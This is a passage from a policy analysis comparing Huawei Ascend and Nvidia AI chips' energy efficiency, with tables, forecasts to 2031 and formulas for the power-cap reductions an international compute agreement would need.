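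The tested chip also had fewer working cores than the full design, which has 72 vector cores. Shan and Patel timed memory reads while adding tasks. Each read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks, 182 with 56 and 391 with 64. The last increase fits a chip with 56 vector cores, where the extra tasks had to wait for a second turn. Huawei sells chips with different numbers of working cores because only a fraction of its dies meet the target for performance and power. The version with the fewest cores has an FP8 peak 22% below that of the best version of the 950DT, so a calculation for an Ascend fleet depends on the exact version of the chip as well as its name.

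The best available figure for whole systems is a projection. Epoch AI expects a sixth building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with capacity for 100,000 950DTs, and assumes the same 76% occupancy. The building would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per installed chip and 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the projection is right, a megawatt of 950DTs would do about 40% less 8-bit arithmetic than a megawatt of the 910Cs now at Horinger.

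The 950 is less efficient than the 910C, which is surprising for a newer generation, but its two processor dies are also much smaller, at about 400 square millimeters each instead of 665. The 950 doubles its speed in FP4, which raises its operations per megawatt to slightly above the 910C's 8-bit rate. The 1.8-kilowatt figure could also be too high. If the 950DT drew 600 watts like the Atlas 350, and the equipment around it added the same proportion of power as in an H100 server, the total would be about 1.1 kilowatts.

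### What DeepSeek's operating figures add

On December 1, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures from its live service on Ascend 950DT chips. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports revenue of 117.9 yuan per chip per hour, against 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competing product, which the article identifies as probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Revenue from the same service at the same prices should be proportional to the work done, so the competing chip did about 2.7 times as much work per hour.

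The measured gap between the two chips is smaller than their peak specifications suggest. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a column on a Chinese technology news site, puts the B200's FP8 peak at 5.6 times that of the Ascend chip. In throughput figures that the column's writer read off DeepSeek's published charts, the Ascend reached 37% to 38% of the B200's throughput at every batch size when reading prompts. When writing answers, its share fell from 93% with eight users per chip to 47% with 64 and 36% with 256.

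With few users per chip, scheduling and communication between chips limit speed more than the hardware does, and good software can make up for much of the difference between Nvidia and Ascend chips. With many users, the chip reads every user's stored conversation at each step, so the Nvidia chip's faster memory and arithmetic matter more. Hardly anyone would run a commercial service at eight users per chip, because each answer would cost too much. 钛媒体 infers from the reported speed of 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek serves around 64 users per chip.

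A cap-setter needs these ratios per watt. The table assumes 2.17 kilowatts per Nvidia chip, as in the first GB200 cluster at Colossus 2, and tries both power estimates for the 950DT:

| Work | Nvidia's lead per chip | Per watt, 950DT at 1.8 kW | Per watt, 950DT at 1.1 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Writing, 256 users per chip | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Writing, 64 users per chip | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
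| Writing, 8 users per chip | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Writing probably uses more of the service's computing than reading does. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, so the chips had to compute only the remaining 2.8%. The revenue figures cover the whole service, though, and give a ratio of 2.7 per chip, or 2.2 per watt at the higher power estimate. That estimate is more comparable to the Nvidia figure because both are meant to include all the IT equipment at a site. A ratio of about 2 is reasonable for serving models, but a single meter reading from a 950DT system could change it substantially.

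### Why Ascend systems need more power

Huawei cannot use the most advanced manufacturing. Its main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features, because export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and has to expose the same layer several times, which raises costs and the risk of defects. Its transistors are also larger, so they take more energy to switch. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

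This explanation fits the 950 better than the 2.3 measured for the 910C, because TSMC made most of the 910C's dies too. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others contained TSMC silicon. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite sanctions. CloudMatrix's efficiency therefore mostly reflects TSMC's 7-nanometer process. Chips from SMIC could do worse, since many of its dies miss their power targets, or somewhat better as its process advances. Applying the 2.3 to a fleet of SMIC-made chips would therefore require new measurements.

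Connecting many weaker chips also takes power. A 910C has about a third of a B200's BF16 performance, so Huawei links 384 of them where Nvidia links 72. Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia designed a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. Still, the optics probably explain only a small part of the gap. If each transceiver drew 5 to 10 watts, together they would use 6% to 12% of the system's power, and removing them would lower the ratio from 2.3 to between 2.0 and 2.2.

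Memory bandwidth is a further constraint, because arithmetic units still draw power while they wait for data. The 910C uses HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, and reads 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used memory similar to that in phones and laptops for the 950PR, because China could not yet make enough high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth.

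Electricity costs have given Huawei little reason to save power. Tom's Hardware reports a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, running a CloudMatrix at full power for a year costs about $270,000, while the system itself reportedly costs $8.2 million. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon rather than power, so it makes sense there to use more power to make up for weak chips. A power cap would limit the input that China has in abundance, so Chinese negotiators are likely to object to it.

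### How much the software still matters

For years, weak software widened the gap between Ascend chips' specifications and their actual performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, the 910C delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance in earlier tests by DeepSeek. The 910C's peak BF16 performance is 79% of the H100's, so its inference performance was about a quarter lower than the peak figures would predict.

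DeepSeek's recent work shows the opposite pattern, with the Ascend 950 running closer to its peak than the B200. In DeepSeek's code for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, the Ascend reaches 98.5% of its peak when reading prompts and 86.1% when writing output, according to 赵. The B200 reaches 54% to 60% of its BF16 peak at the same step. It is still about three times as fast, at 1,350 trillion operations per second when reading, against the Ascend's 425. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature.

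That judgment is safest for DeepSeek's own models, which its engineers tuned by hand for this hardware. Other developers can build on DeepSeek's published code, but they will need to do further work for their own models. Training is also harder than inference. 赵 reports that DeepSeek intends to train its next large model on a coming generation of Ascend chips, so there is no evidence yet from training at that scale. If Ascend training reached only 34% utilization while Nvidia's reached 54%, the ratio of Nvidia's achieved computing to Ascend's would be 3.7 instead of 2.3.

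### Equal caps of 1 gigawatt

The table shows what each kind of fleet would provide if it filled a cap of 1 gigawatt of IT power:

| Fleet | Number format | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks | BF16 | 497,000 | 1.26 million |
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | BF16 | 687,000 | 540,000 |
| Same mix as Colossus 2 | 8-bit | 465,000 | 1.18 million |
| Same mix as Horinger | 8-bit | 665,000 | 480,000 (210,000 to 830,000) |
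| Vera Rubin racks | FP8 | 291,000 | 2.6 million |
| 950DT at 1.8 kW per chip | FP8 | 563,000 | 270,000 |

The range for Horinger assumes that the site's power is fixed. The absolute margin between the Nvidia and Ascend fleets is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, whether calculated from the specifications or from the sites. If efficiency grows 40% a year, a ratio of 2.3 to 2.5 equals about two and a half years of gains.

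The ratio between the newest chips on each side, shown in the last two rows, is about 9, or between 5 and 6 if the 950DT needs only 1.1 kilowatts. These are peak figures in a format that Nvidia designed Rubin to favor, and DeepSeek's results show how far peak ratios can overstate the difference in actual work. Even so, a party that expects its rival to fill a new cap with Vera Rubin racks should not negotiate on the basis of the 2.3 ratio.

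A party with much less compute can still train capable models. At 41% utilization, a gigawatt of GB200s could repeat the DeepSeek-R1 training run in about 2.2 hours, and a gigawatt of 910Cs could do it in about five. But the party with the GB200s could run more than twice as many experiments in the same time.

Until a party using Ascend chips has enough of them to reach its power cap, chip supply, not the cap, limits its computing. By Cottier and Bye's count, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and a gigawatt of CloudMatrix systems needs about three quarters of that number. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips when they can get them, and each one brings the party's average efficiency closer to its rival's.

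If the parties wanted equal computing instead of equal power, the party with 910Cs would need 2.3 to 2.5 gigawatts for each gigawatt of Blackwell chips. It would need 1.8 gigawatts for equal memory bandwidth and 1.1 for equal memory capacity. These unequal caps would be correct only for the chips used to calculate them, so each side would have to declare which chips it runs and accept a recalculation when they change.

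## Judging whether the gap will widen

Under equal power caps, the absolute gap in computing between an Nvidia fleet and an Ascend fleet will almost certainly grow. The ratio of Nvidia's efficiency to Huawei's will probably grow too, from 2.3 today to about 5 by 2031, because most of the speed in Huawei's announced chips comes from more silicon, which draws more power. The second forecast is much less certain because Huawei has not published power figures for its coming chips, and its planned chips look far better in FP4 than in FP8.

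### Ratio, margin and lag

If the 1-gigawatt GB200 and 910C fleets in the previous section both improve by 40% a year, the ratio between them stays at 2.3, but the difference grows from 720,000 H100-equivalents to 3.9 million in five years.

The ratio changes only if one side improves faster:

ratio after t years = ratio today × ((1 + Nvidia's growth) ÷ (1 + Huawei's growth))^t

At 40% against 20%, five years turn 2.3 into 2.3 × (1.4 ÷ 1.2)^5, or about 5. The margin grows to 5.4 million.

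The margin can grow even while the ratio falls. If Nvidia improved by 30% a year and Huawei by 40%, the ratio would drop to 1.6 in five years, yet the margin would more than double, to 1.8 million. To stop the margin from growing next year while Nvidia improves by 40%, Huawei would have to improve by more than 90%, because its percentage gains apply to a smaller base. Almost no plausible growth rate would keep the margin from growing under equal caps, so a negotiator who promised that it would not grow would probably be wrong.

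Analysts often describe the gap as a lag in years. A constant lag means a constant ratio, equal to (1 + yearly growth)^lag. At 40% yearly growth, a three-year lag in performance per watt gives a ratio of 2.7, and a four-year lag gives 3.8. A government should watch the lag or the ratio if it worries about how soon its rival can match it, and the margin if it worries about how many more AI agents its rival can run.

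### Why a per-chip gap is not a per-watt gap

The most detailed forecast of this gap is Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis of Huawei's roadmap. Epoch puts Nvidia's B300 at 13.5 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at 2, a gap of 6.75 times per chip. It expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire used the two companies' roadmaps and got a similar result, with the gap growing from five times to 17.

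A power cap does not count chips, so these figures need converting:

per-watt ratio = per-chip ratio ÷ (power per Nvidia chip ÷ power per Huawei chip)

The 17.5-fold gap per chip compares Rubin with the 950. A Vera Rubin rack draws 3.15 kilowatts per chip. For the 950DT, Huawei lists a 64-chip cabinet with a 100-kilowatt power supply, or 1.56 kilowatts per chip, which is between the two estimates used earlier. Rubin therefore uses about twice as much power per chip, so the gap per watt is about 8.7-fold. The true gap is probably smaller, because a cabinet's power supply is sized for more than the equipment normally draws.

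A lag of the same number of years also produces a smaller gap in performance per watt than in performance per chip. Performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers has grown by about 60% a year, so a lag of three to four years gives a gap of 4 to 6.6 times. Performance per watt has grown by 40% a year, so the same lag gives a gap of only 2.7 to 3.8 times. A claim that Huawei is four years behind and seven times weaker describes the gap per chip, so the sevenfold figure does not apply to a power cap.

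### The record since 2020

Epoch AI found in July 2025 that Chinese chips were catching up in their specifications. The best Western chip had about ten times the computing performance of the best Chinese chip in 2018, but only three times in 2025. Memory bandwidth had grown by about 24% a year on Chinese chips since 2017 and by 13% on others.

The narrowing in computing performance came early in that period. The table compares the leading Ascend and Nvidia chips using each chip's peak 16-bit performance and power rating. The first three rows use data from the same article. The last uses the 950PR, whose 16-bit performance figure comes from Glenn K. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page on the Ascend family.

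| Year | Ascend | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead per chip | Nvidia's lead per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 910A | A100 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 910B | H100 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 910C | B200 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 950PR | Rubin | 9.4 | 2.5 |

In 2020 Huawei had a slight lead in performance per watt. Since then the ratio has moved in Nvidia's favor by about 17% a year, as it would if Nvidia's efficiency grew 40% a year and Huawei's grew 20%. In this format, both companies' actual growth rates were lower, and the gap widened more slowly after 2024 because Nvidia put Rubin's extra silicon into shorter formats. In FP8, Rubin's performance per watt is 5.7 times the 950PR's.

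Nvidia pulled ahead by moving to newer processes that Huawei's manufacturer cannot match, not because of weaker Chinese chip design. The Biren BR100, a Chinese chip from 2022, was rated at 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 550 watts, about 30% more per watt than the H100. Its designer could not sell it because export restrictions cut off its supply of wafers from TSMC. Huawei's 910C also does 38% more 16-bit operations per watt than the A100, the last chip Nvidia made on a 7-nanometer process.

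Manufacturing will therefore strongly affect the ratio. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to have about twice the transistor density of SMIC's at every point through 2030. A constant density gap gives no reason by itself for the ratio to grow, so any widening has to come from how each company uses its transistors.

### Huawei's plans to 2030

At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the new specifications, in petaFLOP/s per chip. The last column compares each chip with Rubin, which reaches 17.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 35 in FP4.

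| Chip | Planned for | FP8 | FP4 | Rubin's lead per chip (FP8, FP4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 17.5, 17.5 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 8.8, 8.8 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 8.8, 4.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 2.4, 1.3 |
| 990 | 2030 | not announced | not announced | |

The earlier schedule makes the forecast of a 17.5-fold gap in 2027 out of date. If Huawei ships the 960DT on time, the gap to Rubin will be about half that for most of the year. Somala and Bye (2026) updated Epoch AI's analysis a week after the announcement, in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, and still expected Huawei to stay around four years behind through 2030. The table supports their forecast, since even the 980 would not match Rubin, which Nvidia is already producing.

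Huawei has also shifted its emphasis toward FP4. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes the plan from a year earlier, in which the 970 would have reached 4 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The new plan has slightly less FP8 performance and 75% more FP4. Nvidia made the same choice with its last two generations.

It is reasonable to expect somewhat less than these plans call for. Huawei promised 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 in FP4 for the 950PR, but the best version delivers 0.92 and 1.78, and the version in the Atlas 350 card delivers 0.80 and 1.56.

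None of the plans give power per chip, the figure that someone setting a cap most needs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 probably on its next process, which is only about 20% denser. Most of the added performance therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A package with twice the silicon does about twice as many operations but draws nearly twice as much power, so under a power cap it has little advantage over two smaller packages.

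The 910C gives a rough idea of how little efficiency has improved. It has twice the 910B's 16-bit performance, but its power rating is 75% higher, at 700 watts instead of 400. Its performance per watt is therefore 14% higher.

Huawei plans to raise FP8 performance per chip 7.2-fold in three years, from the 950 to the 980. If a factor of 1.2 comes from the denser process without extra power, and the remaining factor of 6 increases power use at the same rate as in the 910C, performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.7, or 19% a year. This estimate relies on one earlier chip, but it is the best available basis for the 20% in the widening case.

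The same calculation gives 49% a year for FP4, because the new chips also roughly double the ratio of FP4 to FP8 operations. This is an upper limit, since wider FP4 units also use power. Nvidia already has most of the gain it can get from shorter number formats, so Huawei could narrow the gap for a few years on work that runs in FP4.

Better networking adds a small, one-time efficiency gain. The 960 will use near-packaged optics, which convert signals to light next to the chip rather than in plug-in modules. In a system of 4,096 chips, 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about 134 watts per chip, or 4% to 9% if the 960 and its share of the system draw between 1.6 and 3.1 kilowatts.

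### What stacked logic can save

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, uses 41% less power at equal performance. The same saving in an AI chip would mean 1.7 times the performance per watt, about as much as 18 months of 40% annual growth.

The test conditions make that gain hard to transfer. Epoch AI notes that the stacked chip ran at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, and the older one at 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts. By the rule for switching power given earlier, these settings alone would cut it to

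(0.9 ÷ 1.1)² × (2.5 ÷ 2.75) = 0.67 × 0.91 = 61%

That is a saving of 39%, almost all of the 41%. Stacking still contributed, because the shorter wires presumably let the chip do the same work at a lower clock speed and voltage. But AI chips already run at about 0.7 volts, so there is much less room to lower their voltage than there is for a phone chip at 1.1 volts.

Stacking is also harder with dies as large as an AI chip's. If 70% of the phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work, and about 1% of two-die stacks made from them would work. Heat is also a bigger problem for AI chips, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds.

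Huawei plans to use the technique in Ascend chips from 2030, starting with the 990. By 2031 it wants two stacked layers to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process. But Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to be less power-efficient than a single layer made on that process, because its transistors would not have shrunk.

### Whether Nvidia can keep up its pace

The argument that the gap will widen also depends on Nvidia continuing to improve by 40% a year, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, may offer little more than Rubin. Epoch AI's central guess is 38 petaFLOP/s in FP4, compared with Rubin's 35, though its range extends to twice Rubin's figure. Reports suggest that Rubin Ultra's densest racks have been delayed until 2028, and that Nvidia may give the chip less memory because memory is scarce and expensive.

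TSMC plans packages with up to 14 times the area of the largest single die by 2028, compared with 5.5 times in 2026. Larger packages will raise Nvidia's performance per chip, but they will also use more power, as Huawei's do.

The next large gain in efficiency may not come until Feynman in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that its two stacked layers will have a combined density of over 500 million transistors per square millimeter, or roughly 250 million per layer. That is only about 12% more than Rubin's 224 million. TSMC therefore faces the same slowdown in shrinking transistors as SMIC, though it starts from a better position.

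If stacking saves a lot of power, Nvidia will have it two years before Huawei. A gain as large as the phone chip's would raise the ratio from 2.3 to 3.9. The ratio would fall back after 2030 if the 990 gained as much.

Software could narrow the gap in achieved computing sooner than new chips can. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training is further training of a finished base model, and usually needs far less computing than the original training. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

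Other evidence points the opposite way. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek earlier failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek also has no plans to train on the 950DT, although Huawei designed the chip partly for training, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Better software would give only a one-time gain. Raising utilization from 34% to 54% gives 1.6 times the computing, equal to about 17 months of growth at 40% a year, and after that the ratio depends on hardware again.

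### Whether each side can fill its cap

The efficiency ratio equals the gap in computing only if both parties have enough chips to use all the power their caps allow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table converts the number of chips into megawatts. For each 950PR, it uses the 1.1 kilowatts estimated earlier from the Atlas 350's rating.

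| Chip | Number in 2026 | IT power per chip | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1.1 kW | 825 MW |
| 910C | 430,000 | 1.46 kW | 626 MW |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 1.56 kW | 500 MW |
| All | 1,500,000 | 1.3 kW | 1,951 MW |

One year of Huawei's output can therefore fill a cap of about 2 gigawatts. Dividing 880,000 H100-equivalents by the 476 per megawatt at Horinger gives almost the same answer, 1.85 gigawatts. If the 950s draw 1.8 kilowatts each, the highest estimate used earlier, the total rises to 2.6 gigawatts.

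Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. If about a fifth of the chips are Rubins and the rest GB300s, they need about 14 gigawatts. At these rates, filling a 1-gigawatt cap would take Huawei six months and Nvidia less than four weeks. A 10-gigawatt cap would take Huawei five years and Nvidia about eight months.

Under a large cap, then, chip supply limits China long before power does. Suppose both parties are allowed 10 gigawatts, but China has only enough 910Cs to use 4. If the other party uses its full 10 gigawatts on GB200s, it has about six times as much computing, although GB200s are only 2.3 times as energy-efficient.

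A small cap would narrow the gap. Without a cap, Nvidia's yearly output of computing is roughly 25 times Huawei's. If both sides could fill the cap, the gap in installed computing would shrink to the ratio of their chips' energy efficiency, which is between 2 and 5. The side with weaker chips would therefore do much better under such an agreement than in an unlimited race, even though equal caps look unfair to it.

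Production forecasts for Huawei have been inaccurate. McGuire recalls that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. McGuire's own forecasts for 2026 were 1 million in a middle case and 2 million in an aggressive one.

Demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds supply. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling the chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand in China. TechNode reports in *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a single site there. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver these chips because high-end memory and other parts are scarce. At 1.56 kilowatts each, 160,000 chips would use about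 250 megawatts, a quarter of the power of what 凤凰网 describes as a gigawatt-scale site.

Chinese AI chip output may hardly grow for the next two years. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's Ascend chips improve by 20% a year, that output would need about 1.5 gigawatts of power.

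On optimistic assumptions, China could produce enough memory by 2030 for 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which would draw 13 to 19 gigawatts. A 10-gigawatt cap that China could not fill in 2027 might therefore become binding around the end of the decade. Chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would make that happen sooner.

### Nvidia chips in China's fleet

If a share s of the power in China's fleet goes to Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's efficiency ratio over Ascend is R, the remaining advantage of an all-Nvidia rival is

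R ÷ (s × R + 1 − s)

If R is 2.3, using a quarter of the power for GB200s reduces the advantage from 2.3 to 1.7. If R rises to 5, the same share reduces it from 5 to 2.5. A given share of power for foreign chips therefore cuts the advantage by a larger proportion when the gap between the two makes of chip is wider.

Legal imports could matter more than smuggling. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. If H200 servers draw as much power as H100 servers, those chips would need 3.8 gigawatts. Combined with Huawei's 2026 output, they would provide about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 450 for Huawei's Ascend chips alone. A GB200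 fleet's advantage in computing per megawatt would fall from 2.8 times to 1.9 times.

Some Nvidia chips would lower China's average efficiency. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits, has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists its power rating as 400 watts. The H20 therefore does less than half as many 16-bit operations per watt as the 910C. A party at its cap would benefit from retiring its H20s from training first.

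China's stock already includes many Nvidia chips, although their share of new purchases is falling. According to Epoch AI, about a million reached China legally in 2024, most of them H20s and the similarly restricted H800s, and tens of thousands of more powerful ones were probably smuggled in. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu was claiming that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China.

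A binding power cap makes efficient foreign chips more valuable because developers can no longer make up for lacking them by installing more Ascends. Without a cap, or before it is full, a developer that cannot get a GB200 can match its 16-bit performance with 3.2 Ascend 910Cs. These draw 4.7 kilowatts instead of 2.0, but the extra power costs little where electricity is cheap. Once the cap is full, there is no power for the extra chips, and only more efficient ones can add computing.

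A party that replaced 100 megawatts of 910Cs with about 50,000 smuggled GB200s would gain 71,000 H100-equivalents without changing its power use, so power monitoring would not reveal the swap. Inspectors could detect it only by checking the chips themselves. Smuggled memory, by contrast, lets Huawei build more Ascends but does little for their efficiency, so it helps China most while the country is using less power than its cap allows.

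### Three scenarios to 2031

These scenarios assume that each side has a 1-gigawatt cap and can fill it, and that the Ascend fleet contains no foreign chips. They start with GB200s and 910Cs in 2026 and measure computing in H100-equivalents.

| Scenario | Yearly growth (Nvidia, Huawei) | Nvidia fleet in 2031 | Ascend fleet in 2031 | Ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ratio | 40%, 40% | 6.8 million | 2.9 million | 2.3 | 3.9 million |
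| Widening ratio | 40%, 20% | 6.8 million | 1.3 million | 5.0 | 5.4 million |
| Narrowing ratio | 30%, 40% | 4.7 million | 2.9 million | 1.6 | 1.8 million |

The steady case requires Huawei to double its performance per watt every two years. SMIC's process will not provide that, so Huawei would need better designs, lower-power memory and short number formats all at once. Chinese negotiators could still reasonably propose the steady case as a planning assumption, since TSMC's lead in density is not forecast to grow.

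The widening case is the most likely for training in FP8, because it continues the trend since 2020 and fits the estimate of 19% a year from Huawei's own plans. The wider gap could also arrive early. In DeepSeek's live service, GB200-class chips do about twice as much work per watt as the 950DT, and at ordinary response speeds Rubin does about twice as much as the GB300. Together, these figures suggest that Rubin does about 4 times as much work per watt as the 950DT in actual use. If one party refilled its cap with Rubin and the other with the 950DT, the ratio between them would be most of the way to 5 well before 2031.

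The ratio would narrow only if Nvidia slowed down while Huawei caught up. This is most plausible for work in FP4, where Huawei is about to make gains that Nvidia has already made, and where Rubin Ultra may bring little improvement. Huawei would also have to deliver its chips on time and get enough memory for them.

The first evidence could come in 2027, when the power draw of an Ascend 960DT cabinet can be measured and compared with the 950DT's cabinet rating. A 960DT that delivers its promised 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8 would be on the 40% path if it and its share of the cabinet drew about 2.4 kilowatts, and on the 20% path at 2.8 kilowatts. At 3.1 kilowatts, twice the 950DT's figure, nearly all the added speed would have come from added power.

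## Calculating reductions that offset efficiency gains

If chips gain 40% a year in performance per watt, a power cap has to fall by 29% a year to hold the computing it allows constant. A cap of 1,000 megawatts would fall to 186 megawatts after five years. When two parties' chips improve at different rates, identical cuts can stop their total computing from growing, but the party with the faster-improving chips still gains a larger share of it. Keeping each party's computing constant requires a separate schedule of cuts for each.

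### The constant-compute schedule

Let P₀ be the starting cap, E₀ the starting performance per watt, U the utilization and g the yearly growth in performance per watt, so that 40% growth means g = 0.40. (The fleet formula in the previous sections used g for the continuous rate.) For the computing allowed after t years to equal the computing allowed at the start,

P_t × E₀ × (1 + g)^t × U = P₀ × E₀ × U

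E₀ and U cancel, which leaves

cap in year t = starting cap ÷ (1 + g)^t

To offset an annual efficiency gain of g, each year's power cap must be 1 ÷ (1 + g) of the previous year's, so the yearly cut is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g), or g ÷ (1 + g).

The formula rests on five assumptions:

1. The cap applies to IT power, and the party uses all of it.
2. Utilization stays the same.
3. Efficiency grows at the same rate every year.
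4. The parties measure efficiency in one number format throughout.
5. The party's whole fleet improves as fast as the best chips.

The table applies it to a starting cap of 1,000 megawatts, using three of the growth rates estimated earlier:

| Yearly growth | Yearly cut | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | 794 MW | 630 MW | 500 MW | 315 MW | 99 MW |
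| 34% | 25% | 746 MW | 557 MW | 416 MW | 231 MW | 54 MW |
| 40% | 29% | 714 MW | 510 MW | 364 MW | 186 MW | 35 MW |

Pilz and colleagues also express their 34% estimate as an energy saving of about 25% a year for leading AI supercomputers at constant performance. Their 90% interval for annual growth, 25% to 43%, corresponds to annual cuts of 20% to 30% and a fifth-year cap of 328 to 167 megawatts.

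The percentage cut in the power cap needed to offset an efficiency gain is always smaller than the percentage gain. If negotiators matched 40% annual efficiency growth with 40% annual cuts, the allowed computing would shrink by 16% a year (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84) and by 58% over five years.

More frequent cuts also keep computing closer to its starting level. If efficiency rises smoothly and the cap falls once at the end of each year, computing climbs to 40% above the starting level just before each cut and averages 19% above it. Cutting the cap by 8.1% every quarter lowers it by the same amount over a year, but computing never rises more than 9% above the starting level.

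Chips improve in jumps, so a smooth schedule of power cuts can't match them exactly. Suppose a party had filled its cap with Google's TPU v2 in 2017, replaced all its chips with each new generation, and cut its power by 29% a year. By the BF16 figures given earlier, its computing capacity would have been 128% of the starting level when the v4 arrived in 2021, 35% just before it switched to Ironwood in 2025, and 100% just after. It returns to 100% because the 29% cut offsets annual efficiency growth of 40%, which is the average over those same eight years. A party that buys from several suppliers and replaces its chips gradually would see smaller swings.

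### Following the fleet instead of the best chips

The fifth assumption is the least realistic, because fleets contain old chips. But once the mix of ages is stable, the fleet's average efficiency grows at the same rate as the frontier's, so the percentage cuts are the same.

A young fleet needs different timing. Take the earlier example of a party that had been tripling its power every year, starts at 77% of frontier efficiency, and retires chips at five years. Dividing 1,000 megawatts by the growth in its fleet average gives the second schedule below:

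| Years after the start | Cap following the frontier | Cap following the fleet average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 714 MW | 990 MW |
| 2 | 510 MW | 943 MW |
| 3 | 364 MW | 833 MW |
| 4 | 260 MW | 500 MW |
| 5 | 186 MW | 186 MW |

The gentler-looking fleet schedule is easy to exploit because it assumes that the party keeps its chips for five years. If the party replaced its whole fleet every 18 months, its average efficiency in year three would be 2.8 times the starting level. On 833 megawatts, it would have 2.3 times as much computing as it started with.

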